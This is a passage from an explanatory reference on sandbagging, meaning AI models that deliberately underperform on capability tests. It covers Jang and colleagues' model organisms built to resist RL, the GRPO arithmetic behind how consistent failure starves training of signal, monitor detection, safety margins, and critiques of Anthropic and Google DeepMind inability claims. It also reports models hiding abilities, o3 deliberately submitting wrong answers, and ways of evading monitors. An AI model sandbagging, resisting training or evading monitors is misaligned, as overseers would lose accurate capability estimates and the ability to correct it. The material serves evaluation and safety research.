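To study the last requirement, Jang and colleagues built model organisms from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, and used GRPO to try to restore their performance. The biosecurity tasks came from the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The AI research tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write fast code for the chips that run AI models.

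Some models underperformed on every task of a given kind. Others did so only when the prompt contained a sign of a safety test, such as a reference to AISI's testing software. The researchers could remove the sign to confirm that these models could still do the tasks.

| Task | Model | Result of RL |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Told to underperform, with no special training | Recovered within 100 steps |
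| KernelBench | Trained to underperform | Stayed well below its real ability for over 500 steps |
| WMDP-Bio | Tried to answer wrongly | Rose from 25% to over 50% |
| WMDP-Bio | Always tried to choose the shortest answer | Stayed flat |
| BigCodeBench | Weakly resistant when it saw signs of a test | Reached two to three times its starting score |
| BigCodeBench | Strongly resistant when it saw signs of a test | Stayed flat during training |
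| WMDP-Bio with web search | Resistant when it saw signs of a test | Got worse in that context and better elsewhere |

The GRPO calculation explains why the two models that answered WMDP-Bio questions without web search ended up with such different results. A model that always chooses the shortest answer gets a given question right every time or wrong every time, so none of its groups have mixed rewards. A model that guesses at random has the same average score of about 25%, but 90% of its groups of eight have mixed rewards and so provide a training signal.

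The shortest-answer model followed its rule only about 80% of the time, but it resisted training better than a model that followed the wrong-answer strategy 95% of the time. The main comparison used groups of four. With groups of eight, training worked faster, and the shortest-answer model stopped resisting in one run after roughly 500 steps.

Resisting training was harder on the programming tasks, where several tests check each program. Two failed programs may pass different numbers of tests and so earn different rewards, which GRPO can learn from. Evaluators could use this by giving partial credit, for instance for each stage of a simulated network attack.

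The flat results also need qualification. On separate test problems, the strongly resistant BigCodeBench model improved by about as many points as it did when there was no sign of a test. The model with web search became less accurate even though most of the reward was for accuracy. It also learned to search more often, which earned a smaller reward, so the training may have reinforced searching instead of accuracy.

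### What exposed or undid the resistance

Jang and colleagues could detect these models without much difficulty. They had a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, rate how suspicious each attempt looked. It reliably distinguished the exploration hackers from smaller, honest Qwen models, even when it saw only the final program and a short justification. It did slightly worse with minimal instructions about what to look for. Weight noise, the general detection method described earlier, also detected the models. On BigCodeBench, moderate noise temporarily raised the score where a model was holding back and lowered it where the model was not.

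Monitors that read the models' reasoning could detect underperformance more easily, because the models wrote out their plans to underperform. Jang and colleagues warn that future models might hide such reasoning or do without it. Success with these models is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would catch a model that did either. In the auditing game, reading the answers did not expose Cedar, which did not need to reason about failing.

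Supervised fine-tuning restored performance where RL had failed. On biology questions with web search, ten steps raised accuracy in the test context from 80% to 98%. On the virology test, the same model recovered within 60 steps. The weakly resistant programming model needed about 80 steps and the strongly resistant one about 100. The researchers fine-tuned both programming models on the best demonstrations from a model with only 4 billion parameters.

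The biology model answered 80% of questions correctly at the start, so it was hiding only 18 points, and few developers would have concluded that it lacked the knowledge. The programming model is a better example of a misleading score, because it passed about 20% of tests when it saw signs of an evaluation and 65% when it did not.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on supervised fine-tuning involves "optimistic assumptions". On long, difficult tasks, developers hope RL will discover the good demonstrations that fine-tuning requires. Supervised fine-tuning, the method that worked best, is therefore hardest to use on the tasks where evaluators most need RL. Ryd and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training on a weaker model's answers before using RL.

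### Reasoning about training without acting on it

The researchers also audited unmodified commercial models. In one experiment, they told each model that it was in RL training and that showing high ability would lead to retraining or shutdown. They varied the help they gave, from a bare description of the training to a complete strategy for underperforming. Another AI model then read the responses and judged whether any underperformance was meant to avoid a training update or served another purpose, such as withholding dangerous information.

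Most models answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers for safety reasons when they had the least help. With the most help, accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When most of the other models underperformed, it was still usually for safety reasons rather than to influence training.

In a second experiment, twelve models had to learn about the training from files while answering virology questions. The judge classified 23.3% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained full information and 17.9% when they contained the least. Many models read the files and reasoned about the training, but still answered as well as they could. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can reason strategically but lack the tendency to act on that reasoning.

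A rate of 17.9% would usually be too low to defeat RL, though it may seem high for models that supposedly have no spontaneous tendency to do this. Suppose a model solves a task 60% of the time when it tries, and deliberately fails on a random 18% of attempts. Its success rate is still about 49%, so more than 99% of its groups of eight attempts give RL a signal. To bring that share below 1%, the model would have to fail deliberately on about 99.8% of attempts.

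This calculation is not conclusive for every model, because rates differed widely and an average can hide a model that holds back far more often. The audit also involved no training, so it could not show whether any of these models would keep underperforming as their weights changed. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, and OpenAI has reported that newer models recognise tests more often.

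### From built resistance to unprompted resistance

Jang and colleagues built models to resist RL and showed that RL can fail to restore an ability that a model has. A flat reward curve is therefore not enough to support a claim that a model lacks an ability. The experiments provide much less evidence about how often this would happen with a model that nobody had built to resist.

Some evidence suggests that unprompted resistance would be hard. The researchers needed careful design and many rounds of adjustment to make models that resisted reliably. The models that were only instructed to underperform are perhaps the closest to a model that decides to underperform by reasoning about its situation. RL restored the performance of most of these within 100 to 150 steps, though adding examples of subtle failure to the instruction made one of them considerably more resistant. However, a larger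 model might carry out its own plan more consistently than a 14-billion-parameter model follows an instruction.

A resisting model may also have little room for error. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes a possible cascade. The model slips and makes a good attempt, training reinforces it, and the model becomes a little less inclined to sandbag. It then makes more good attempts, which are reinforced too. But RL recovered performance at a reasonable but not extremely fast pace when Greenblatt and colleagues used it on password-locked models, which Redwood Research counts as some evidence against a rapid cascade.

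*Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* argues that a model can most easily avoid a reward when it already knows what would earn it and that action is very different from anything it might do by accident. The secret Linux flaw meets both conditions. A model that does not know which approach works is more likely to stumble on it. This pattern adds to the risk, because an inability claim is most dangerous when the model already has the skill, which is also when hiding it is easiest.

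The choice of algorithm may matter too. Jang and colleagues used one implementation of GRPO on one family of models for all their RL experiments. They suspect that GRPO is easier to resist than PPO, an older method that compares each attempt with a separately trained prediction of the reward. GRPO compares each attempt with others in the same group, so a model that fails every attempt also lowers the standard. Jang and colleagues expect the basic problem to remain with either method, since both train the model on its own attempts.

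### Suggesting strategies and checking them

Clymer's Redwood Research essay proposes that developers have a person, rather than the model, suggest a strategy, such as looking for a weakness in a server's login page. The person then checks that the model follows it competently. If the person can verify this, further training may not be necessary.

Clymer also describes an automated version. Developers fine-tune one model to suggest the strategies that people would think of after long reflection, and another to check how well the tested model carries them out. If performance is suspiciously poor, the system alerts a person, who writes better actions to train the tested model on through supervised fine-tuning.

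Experiments on ordinary models show that this kind of help can restore the missing signal. Qu and colleagues gave a model the opening of a human solution to each hard problem and had it continue. After RL, the model solved 10% more of the hard training problems without that help, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Beliaev adjusted the length of the opening to keep the success rate near 50%, then gradually removed it. For the smallest model, this more than doubled accuracy on new problems compared with plain GRPO using the same training compute.

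Neither experiment used a sandbagging model. Such a model could accept a good opening and then spoil the rest of the answer. The opening would still help if it made the answer harder to spoil. If the opening raised the success rate from 0.1% to 20%, the share of useful groups would rise from 0.8% to 83%.

Evaluators could also have several models attempt the same task and train all of them on the best attempt. To keep an ability hidden, the models would have to agree on what to avoid, and a mistake by any one of them would expose the ability in all of them. Redwood Research expects this method to help less when every model can easily tell which actions would earn the reward, because they could then avoid the same actions without communicating.

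Guidance works only for strategies that someone can think of and judge. A person could tell the model to search Linux for security flaws, but a checker who doesn't know about the secret flaw can't tell a careless search from a thorough one that found nothing. Evaluators can plant flaws and train the model to report them, as Redwood Research suggests for models that review other models' work. This should get the model to report flaws it thinks a person might have planted or already know about, but it may not work for a flaw the model is confident no human could have found.

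## Setting a safety margin from measured recovery

Even good elicitation may leave some of a model's ability hidden, so a developer has to decide how far below the capability threshold a score must fall before it supports a claim that the model lacks the capability. In his essay for Redwood Research, Clymer accepts that some underperformance may remain after training, provided a safety margin covers it. If that underperformance is accidental, the developer can use past testing errors to estimate how large the margin should be. If it is deliberate, the developer needs to know how much hidden ability the elicitation procedure would recover.

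### Margins in the EU Code and Anthropic's earlier policies

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers who sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must suit the risk and allow for later improvements in the model, errors in the assessment and failures of the safeguards. When considering possible errors, developers may look at factors such as under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or how to calculate it, but Measure 7.2 requires the developer to give the EU's AI Office details of the margin it used and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

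METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) bases the margin on how uncertain the assessment is. One example threshold is solving, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. A developer could add a margin by lowering either number, for instance by acting once the model solves 30% of the eight-hour challenges or half of the four-hour ones.

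Anthropic set a numerical safety margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The margin was measured in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without improvements in training techniques. Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the level of concern. It would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If a model narrowly avoided the warning, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern. That remaining factor had to cover training that continued during the tests and errors in the tests.

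Anthropic's scoring of its tests for autonomous abilities added a further margin. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks was enough to trigger the warning. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would pass such a task about 65% of the time. Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably raise such a model's success rate a lot with little difficulty.

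By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic's policy required comprehensive testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic counted that progress in months because it could not measure the effect on a model. The policy also included "headroom" in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the months after testing, though Anthropic acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

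Anthropic had already found the sixfold margin hard to apply. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, included on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. It had relied on observations and rough predictions because its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

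A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team later clarified in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. A large enough distance can make up for a poor estimate of the error, but less so as models approach the threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this scheme with the argument-based policy described earlier.

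### Estimating gains from better elicitation

A developer can estimate the ordinary shortfall by comparing the same model's scores with its usual set-up and with the best one available. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs for models to fix. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored about 33% with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%. The better scaffolds typically gave the model more tools or computing power, and often included prompts written for that benchmark. A 20-point margin would not have covered this 29-point difference.

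Fine-tuning can also raise an honest model's score. In the auditing game, fine-tuning on one correct demonstration raised some honest models' scores by ten points. A developer should measure the combined gain from fine-tuning and scaffolding, because a good scaffold may already provide some of the improvement that fine-tuning would.

The computing budget for each attempt also affects how many tasks a model solves. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that the institute ran alongside Irregular, another evaluator of AI models' hacking abilities. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

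A developer can use that pattern to calculate a margin. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the developer tests with 10 million tokens but attackers could use 50 million, the attackers have about 2.3 more doublings, so the margin should be about 12.5 points. The developer could also run the larger test. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, although a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

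Projecting the same gain per doubling to very large budgets may overstate what a model can do, which is the safer error for an inability claim. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks. The systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase eventually shrank.

Gains also depend on the subject. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success on software tasks rose by about 25% when AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. AISI found that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. A margin based on medical questions would therefore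 probably be too small for hacking.

Gains measured on past models may also understate the gains for the next one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, and found that newer generations usually did better at large token budgets, where they could solve harder tasks. The Decoder reports that the length of task leading models could complete rose from about two hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. AISI had used the smaller budget to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledged that this understated what the models could do.

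MIRI, an AI safety research organisation, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match the original. At that rate, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is equivalent to using about 8.5 times as much training compute, which alone would have exceeded Anthropic's old sixfold margin. The comparison is rough, because the rate varies between tasks and effective compute is not quite the same as training compute.

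A developer can use a record of past gains to set a margin with a known chance of failure. Suppose later elicitation raised the scores of ten earlier models by at most 12 points. If the next model's gain comes from the same distribution, the chance that it exceeds all ten is 1 in 11, so a margin of 12 points would fail about 9% of the time. Using the largest gain from 19 earlier models would lower this to 5%. If newer models tend to gain more, as AISI's results suggest, the real chance of failure is higher.

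Elicitation results need a safety margin because, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. One conservative policy would be to put in more effort, weighted by quality, than an attacker probably would, but Google DeepMind thinks this would probably be too conservative and a poor use of effort. It leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

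### Why past gains do not bound a deliberate shortfall

The 9% calculation assumes that the next model's hidden ability is like another draw from the record. This can be roughly true of an accidental shortfall, because a missing tool lowers the score by the same number of points whatever margin the developer has chosen. But a sandbagging model, like the one in the first section's example, can deliberately underperform by more than the margin. Developers publish their frameworks, so its training data may even include the margin.

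Sandbagging can also distort the record. Suppose an earlier model deliberately kept its score at 47 with a simple scaffold, with a better scaffold and with a larger token budget. The developer would record a gain of zero and take this as evidence that its tests were accurate. Several such models in the record would make the margin smaller. The Code's suggestion to consider the accuracy of similar past assessments has the same weakness, because a developer can count only the errors that someone later discovered.

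In its 2023 policy, Anthropic foresaw that a more advanced model with harmful goals might be aware enough to conceal its abilities in some tests. But the policy's safety margin limited only how much a model could grow between tests, not how much ability it could hide during one. Anthropic also suggested larger margins for more dangerous models to account for progress in elicitation techniques, but these would not have limited hidden ability either.

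The Code's term "under-elicitation" covers both deliberate and accidental shortfalls, so a developer who signs the Code has reason to include both in the margin. Setting the margin for deliberate shortfalls requires evidence of how well the elicitation procedure works on models known to be hiding capabilities.

### Estimating full ability from a partial recovery

The following formula is this reference's own illustration, not an established method. Let *B* be the model's score before elicitation training, *E* its score afterwards, and *F* the score it would get if it stopped hiding anything. The recovery rate *r* is then:

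r = (E − B) ÷ (F − B)

In a model organism, the evaluator knows *F* and can calculate *r*. In a real model, *F* is unknown. If the evaluator assumes that the same *r* applies, rearranging the formula gives an estimate:

F = B + (E − B) ÷ r

Suppose a model scores 10% on a hacking test, training raises this to 40%, and the capability threshold is 50%. If the procedure restores 88% of hidden performance, the model's full score is estimated at 10 + 30 ÷ 0.88, or about 44%, which is below the threshold. At 36% recovery, the estimate rises to about 93%, far above the threshold. The table also shows the result with 5 points added for ordinary error.

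| Recovery rate | Estimated full ability | With 5 points for ordinary error | Below the 50% threshold with this margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 45% | Yes |
| 88% | 44% | 49% | Yes |
| 75% | 50% | 55% | No |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | No |
| 36% | 93% | 98% | No |

The model has the same two scores in every row, so it would pass every time under a fixed margin of 8 points. Under the formula, the required margin depends on how far training moved the score and how much the procedure usually misses. If 5 points are allowed for ordinary error, the developer would need to show a recovery rate of at least 86% for the model to pass.

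The margin for ordinary error is still needed because the formula estimates only what the model would score if it tried. In the first section's example, a model with a true ability of 75 scored 47, with 20 points hidden on purpose and 8 missing for ordinary reasons. A procedure with a recovery rate of 40% would raise its score to 55, still below the threshold of 60. The formula gives 47 + 8 ÷ 0.4, or 67, and adding the ordinary margin of 8 brings the total to 75.

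The rates of 88% and 36% match Ryd and colleagues' results on mathematics, where the lower rate came from a model that could tell training from deployment. If these rates are shares of the full score rather than of the hidden part, the estimate would be *E* ÷ *r*, which gives 45% for the first rate and 111% for the second. A score above 100% is impossible, so a result like 111% would mean that the rate did not fit the model under test.

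If training does not change the score, the formula gives no useful limit. With *B* and *E* both at 10%, it returns 10% for any positive recovery rate *r*. This does not show that the model is weak, because a procedure that restores nothing would also leave the score at 10%, whatever the model could really do. In that case *r* is zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. An unchanged score supports the claim that the model lacks the capability only if there is separate evidence that the procedure would have worked on this model.

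The estimate depends on several other assumptions:

- **The recovery rate carries over.** The real model must respond to training at least as well as the model organisms did, on similar tasks and with the same access and budget.
- **Recovery is proportional.** The procedure must restore about the same share whether a model hides 10 points or 60. A password lock that works like a switch breaks this assumption, because training may restore almost everything or almost nothing.
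- **The gain comes from hidden ability.** If training also teaches the model something new, the estimate will be too high.
- **The scores are accurate.** The formula divides any error in *E* − *B* by *r*. An error of 3 points becomes about 3.4 points at a rate of 88%, but more than 8 at 36%.

When elicitation also teaches the model, the estimate is safer but can penalise honest models. For example, if a demonstration teaches an honest model how the task works, its score might improve from 30% to 40%. The estimate would then be 41% with a recovery rate of 88%, but 58% with a rate of 36%. At 58%, the developer would have to apply stronger safeguards that the model did not need. A better elicitation procedure therefore saves the developer money and makes the claim more reliable.

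A model that controls its response to training can make the formula underestimate its ability. If it could score 75% but lets training raise its score only from 47% to 48%, a recovery rate of 88% gives an estimate of about 48%. The formula is useful only if the training, rather than the model, determines how much ability is recovered. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers comes closer to meeting this condition than reinforcement learning does.

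### Measuring the recovery rate

Stress-testing an elicitation procedure means applying it to model organisms. Greenblatt and colleagues chose artificial models for this because researchers know of only a few natural cases in which a model had an ability that prompting failed to elicit.

A developer could do this in five steps:

1. A red team copies the model under test, or one as similar as possible, and trains the copy to underperform.
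2. The team confirms with a password or some other trigger that the copy can still do the tasks.
3. A separate group applies the elicitation procedure without knowing the trigger, using no more time, data or computing power than it will use on the real model.
4. The red team reveals the full score, and the developer calculates the recovery rate.
5. The developer repeats this with many organisms and reports the lowest rates as well as the average.

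The model organisms should include some that sandbag on only a few tasks, like the model in Clymer's collusion example. Training is less likely to correct such narrow sandbagging, so testing only organisms that underperform on every task could overestimate the recovery rate.

An average can also mislead when recovery is all or nothing. If a procedure restores everything in half of the organisms and nothing in the rest, the average is 50%, but no organism has a rate near 50%. For an organism that does not respond, the formula returns that organism's starting score. When recovery follows this pattern, the developer should estimate how often the procedure fails rather than put the average into the formula.

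#### How many organisms a developer would need

Suppose a procedure counts as successful if it restores at least 88% of the hidden performance, and it succeeds on all ten organisms. If its true failure rate is *q* and the organisms are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 26%. Ten successes out of ten are therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a procedure that fails on up to about 26% of sandbagging models.

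| Organisms tested, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one failure, the developer would need 93 organisms instead of 59 to show a failure rate below 5%. The published experiments are much smaller. Le and colleagues restored at least 94% of the difference in all eleven of their locked models, which would leave an upper limit of 24% on the failure rate even if the models were independent.

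The chance that a released model is hiding a dangerous ability may be lower than the failure rate, because most models may not be sandbagging. If a developer thought there was a 10% chance that its model was sandbagging, a failure rate of 26% would leave a 2.6% chance that the model was sandbagging and the procedure had failed. A failure rate of 5% would leave a 0.5% chance. The 10% is invented for this example, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure.

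Independent tests are also hard to create. Fifty-nine copies of one model, locked by the same method with 59 different passwords, are closer to one test repeated 59 times than to 59 independent tests. If a red team used ten methods to make 59 organisms, and all organisms made by the same method gave the same result, the developer would have only ten independent results and an upper limit of 26%. To make the tests more independent, developers could vary the base model, the hidden skill, the training method and the people who build the organisms.

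### What a larger sample cannot fix

The upper limit applies to the kind of organism the red team builds. Real sandbaggers may be harder to elicit, as Taylor and colleagues warned after the auditing game. Testing more organisms of the same kind would make the estimate of the limit more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the limit applies to a real model.

A developer can at least report how wrong the recovery rate could be before the conclusion changes. In the earlier example, the rate was 88%, and the estimate would reach the 50% threshold if the rate fell to 75%. If the rate for natural sandbaggers were 44%, half the rate for the organisms, the estimate would be 78% and the inability claim would fail, even if every calculation about the organisms was correct.

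Another option is to use the lowest recovery rate that a capable red team can achieve when it knows the elicitation procedure in advance. This protects better against adaptation, but the developer must decide how much freedom to give the red team. A weak team may produce a rate that is too high, while a strong one may build a model on which the procedure restores almost nothing, as Jang and colleagues did for reinforcement learning. In that case no score could pass, and the developer would have to argue that a real model is unlikely to resist elicitation as well as the organism did. The sample of organisms can't show whether that is true.

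#### Abilities that nobody knows how to elicit

To calculate a recovery rate, researchers need the organism's full score, which in practice is the best score they can get with the trigger that unlocks the hidden ability. The full score leaves out any ability that nobody has ever got the organism to show.

Suppose a model organism scores 20% when it sandbags and 70% with its password, and training raises the sandbagging score to 64%. The recovery rate appears to be 88%. If the model could really score 90% with a strategy that no evaluator has thought of, the true rate is 63%. The researchers cannot detect the difference, because the password restores only the performance they already knew about.

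Redwood Research gives an example of an ability that evaluators might overlook. A model might identify the owner of an anonymous Twitter account from its style and content, whereas a human tester in a hurry probably would not. The model could use such facts to convince an AI monitor that it was not taking part in a test. Evaluators who had not thought of this skill could not demonstrate it, build a model organism that hides it, or reward it reliably.

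Fine-tuning on known tasks also reveals little about some future improvements. Greenblatt and colleagues exclude gains from new tools, agent scaffolds and very large training runs that teach a model new skills. A developer has to cover these gains in the margin for ordinary error, again using past gains as the main guide.

#### A model that hides its skill at resisting

The recovery rate may also depend on how well the real model can resist elicitation. A developer could measure this with the test Balesni and colleagues proposed, which instructs the model to resist fine-tuning, but a model can sandbag that test too. If it deliberately resisted poorly, the measured recovery rate might be 95% when the real rate on the dangerous task was much lower.

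Developers would rely less on the model's cooperation if they trained a copy to resist instead of just asking it to, but the copy would learn only the methods the red team knew how to teach. Developers could also measure resistance in earlier models and look for a trend, but a new model might resist better than the trend suggests and hide that improvement when tested.

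## How developers have argued inability in safety reports

Google DeepMind made an early inability claim about *scheming*, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed tests of two abilities they believe a model needs to scheme successfully. Five tests measure *stealth*, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Eleven measure *situational awareness*, the ability of a model to reason about itself, its surroundings and its deployment in ways that serve a goal.

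The researchers argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming in real use. None of the leading models they tested, including Gemini, showed a concerning level of either ability. The tests cover only prerequisites for scheming, so a model that passed them might still be unable to scheme, but its developer would need a different argument for its safety. The approach is attractive because a developer does not have to determine the model's goals.

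### Why the argument is circular

A model would need the abilities these tests measure to fail them on purpose. It would need situational awareness to recognise the test and work out that a low score would help it, and stealth to give wrong answers without raising suspicion. A low score could therefore come from a model that lacks these abilities or from one that is using them to hide them.

How much a failed test is worth depends on how likely a capable model would be to hide. Suppose a developer starts with a probability *c* that its model has the ability, and a probability *h* that a capable model would successfully hide it. If every capable model that tries will pass, then

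P(capable, given a failed test) = ch ÷ (ch + 1 − c)

The table uses an invented starting probability of 20%.

| Chance that a capable model would hide the ability | Chance that a model that failed is capable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the developer has learned nothing from the test. To know which row applies, the developer needs to estimate *h*, which depends on the model's goals. The inability argument was supposed to work without any assessment of those goals.

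Earlier models can supply some evidence, because if stealth improves gradually, the first models to have any would probably hide it clumsily, and someone might notice. This evidence is weaker when a new model is much more capable than the last. Failing a test on purpose may also take less skill than scheming in real use, so the tests could become untrustworthy before the model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's o3 deliberately submitted wrong answers in the chemistry test described earlier, although it wrote down what it was doing.

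### Anthropic's February 2026 report

Anthropic (2025) made a similar argument in a pilot report on its Claude Opus 4 model. It claimed that the model was unreliable on highly complex tasks, was weak at deception and had no consistent dangerous goals. It added that it was not highly confident in its elicitation of the model's deceptive abilities. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic rated the risk as very low but not negligible.

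Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February gave the same rating to sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic supported the rating with four claims:

1. Its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals.
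2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 was too limited at unwritten reasoning and complex long-term plans to do ambitious harm without being caught.

The last two are inability claims. Anthropic's main test for the third was SHADE-Arena, which gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task and measures whether it can complete both without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in writing and the monitor could read that reasoning, and 16% of the time without written reasoning. The 18% rate was higher than that of other recent models.

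Anthropic concluded that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would be overwhelmingly likely to be caught. That is reasonable for a plan with several steps. At an 18% success rate, three independent attempts would all succeed only about 0.6% of the time. But a harm that took only one successful act would have nearly a one in five chance of succeeding. Anthropic acknowledged that the test did not provide strong evidence, partly because there were no human scores for comparison.

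Anthropic did only light elicitation, trying several prompts but no targeted fine-tuning, and acknowledged that the model might have succeeded under other circumstances. Anthropic had no confidence in the result of a second test, which measured whether a model can time harmful acts to escape notice, because it found that Opus 4.6 was clearly under-elicited.

#### Could sandbagging distort the picture?

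Anthropic considered this question in the report and answered it differently for each kind of test. It had trained Opus 4.6 to do well on mathematics and software engineering, so it judged that the model was unlikely to be able to sandbag on tests of those skills. This is the on-distribution training argument from earlier sections, and it is weaker if the training used only reinforcement learning.

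The argument does not extend to the stealth tests, because Anthropic had not designed any of the training to raise or lower performance on sabotage tasks. Anthropic wrote that sandbagging was harder to rule out there, but that it still thought sandbagging unlikely for the reasons behind its first claim. In the formula above, this means Anthropic was arguing that *h* is small.

Anthropic drew its reasons from evidence other than the stealth scores, so the argument is not strictly circular. People had used earlier Claude models widely, including for important work, without seeing the warning signs that Anthropic would expect from a model with hidden goals. Anthropic also judged its training tasks too narrow to reward seeking power. To check this, it had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each training environment for such incentives on a scale from 0 to 100, and no completed rating exceeded 18. Its researchers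 had also found it difficult to deliberately build models with consistent hidden goals.

However, the third claim now depends on the first. If Anthropic's training had produced a model with dangerous goals, that model would have had a reason to fail the stealth tests deliberately, which would also have weakened the evidence that it could not hide its goals. The two claims therefore give less protection than two independent ones would.

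Anthropic had also tested its audit methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately given an odd behaviour. In one exercise, an automated auditor working without human help identified the behaviour in seven out of ten models. One of the three it missed was underperforming at research in a way that the auditor could confuse with ordinary weakness. This failure is the most relevant to sandbagging, and it occurred with a much weaker model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose underperformance came only from its system prompt.

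Anthropic reported no evidence of sandbagging in its dangerous-capability tests. Scores on two weapons-related tests had fallen modestly during training for reasons Anthropic could not explain, but it did not believe sandbagging was the cause. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a "lightweight" check behind this finding, in which a model graded a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts. thezvi thinks Anthropic is assuming that a sandbagging model would mention its plan in writing at least sometimes, and expects this assumption to fail when it matters most. thezvi would also be very sceptical of any model that failed a stealth test, "since its incentive is to fail".

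#### What METR made of it

Anthropic also published the sabotage argument separately, as a *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. In its March review, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that similar behaviour remained undetected. It recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of hidden misaligned reasoning.

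These criticisms apply more to the second claim than to the stealth scores. But if the assessment misses minor misbehaviour that a model is not trying hard to hide, finding no misbehaviour is weaker evidence that *h* is small.

METR was more critical of another part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that it lacked the ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

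As with Google's use of its own models, sandbagging would be harder here than on a test. But the threshold in the survey question was high. The model might greatly speed up research without replacing anyone, since the staff estimated that it raised their productivity by 152% on average, with individual estimates from 30% to 700%.

The tests also suggested that the standard scaffold limited the model's performance. On one task, making code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new scaffold, more than double its result with the standard one. Anthropic had associated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. It said the model was in a "gray zone" where the distance to the threshold was unclear, but still judged it to be below the threshold. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately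 supported its rating.

### A narrower claim for Mythos Preview

By April, Anthropic could no longer rely on most of its claims about limited ability. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the company used heavily internally and had released only to selected customers. Anthropic believed the model might be able to perform every task in the report's sabotage scenarios if it had enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The remaining inability claim was therefore that the model could not act covertly and reliably without practice.

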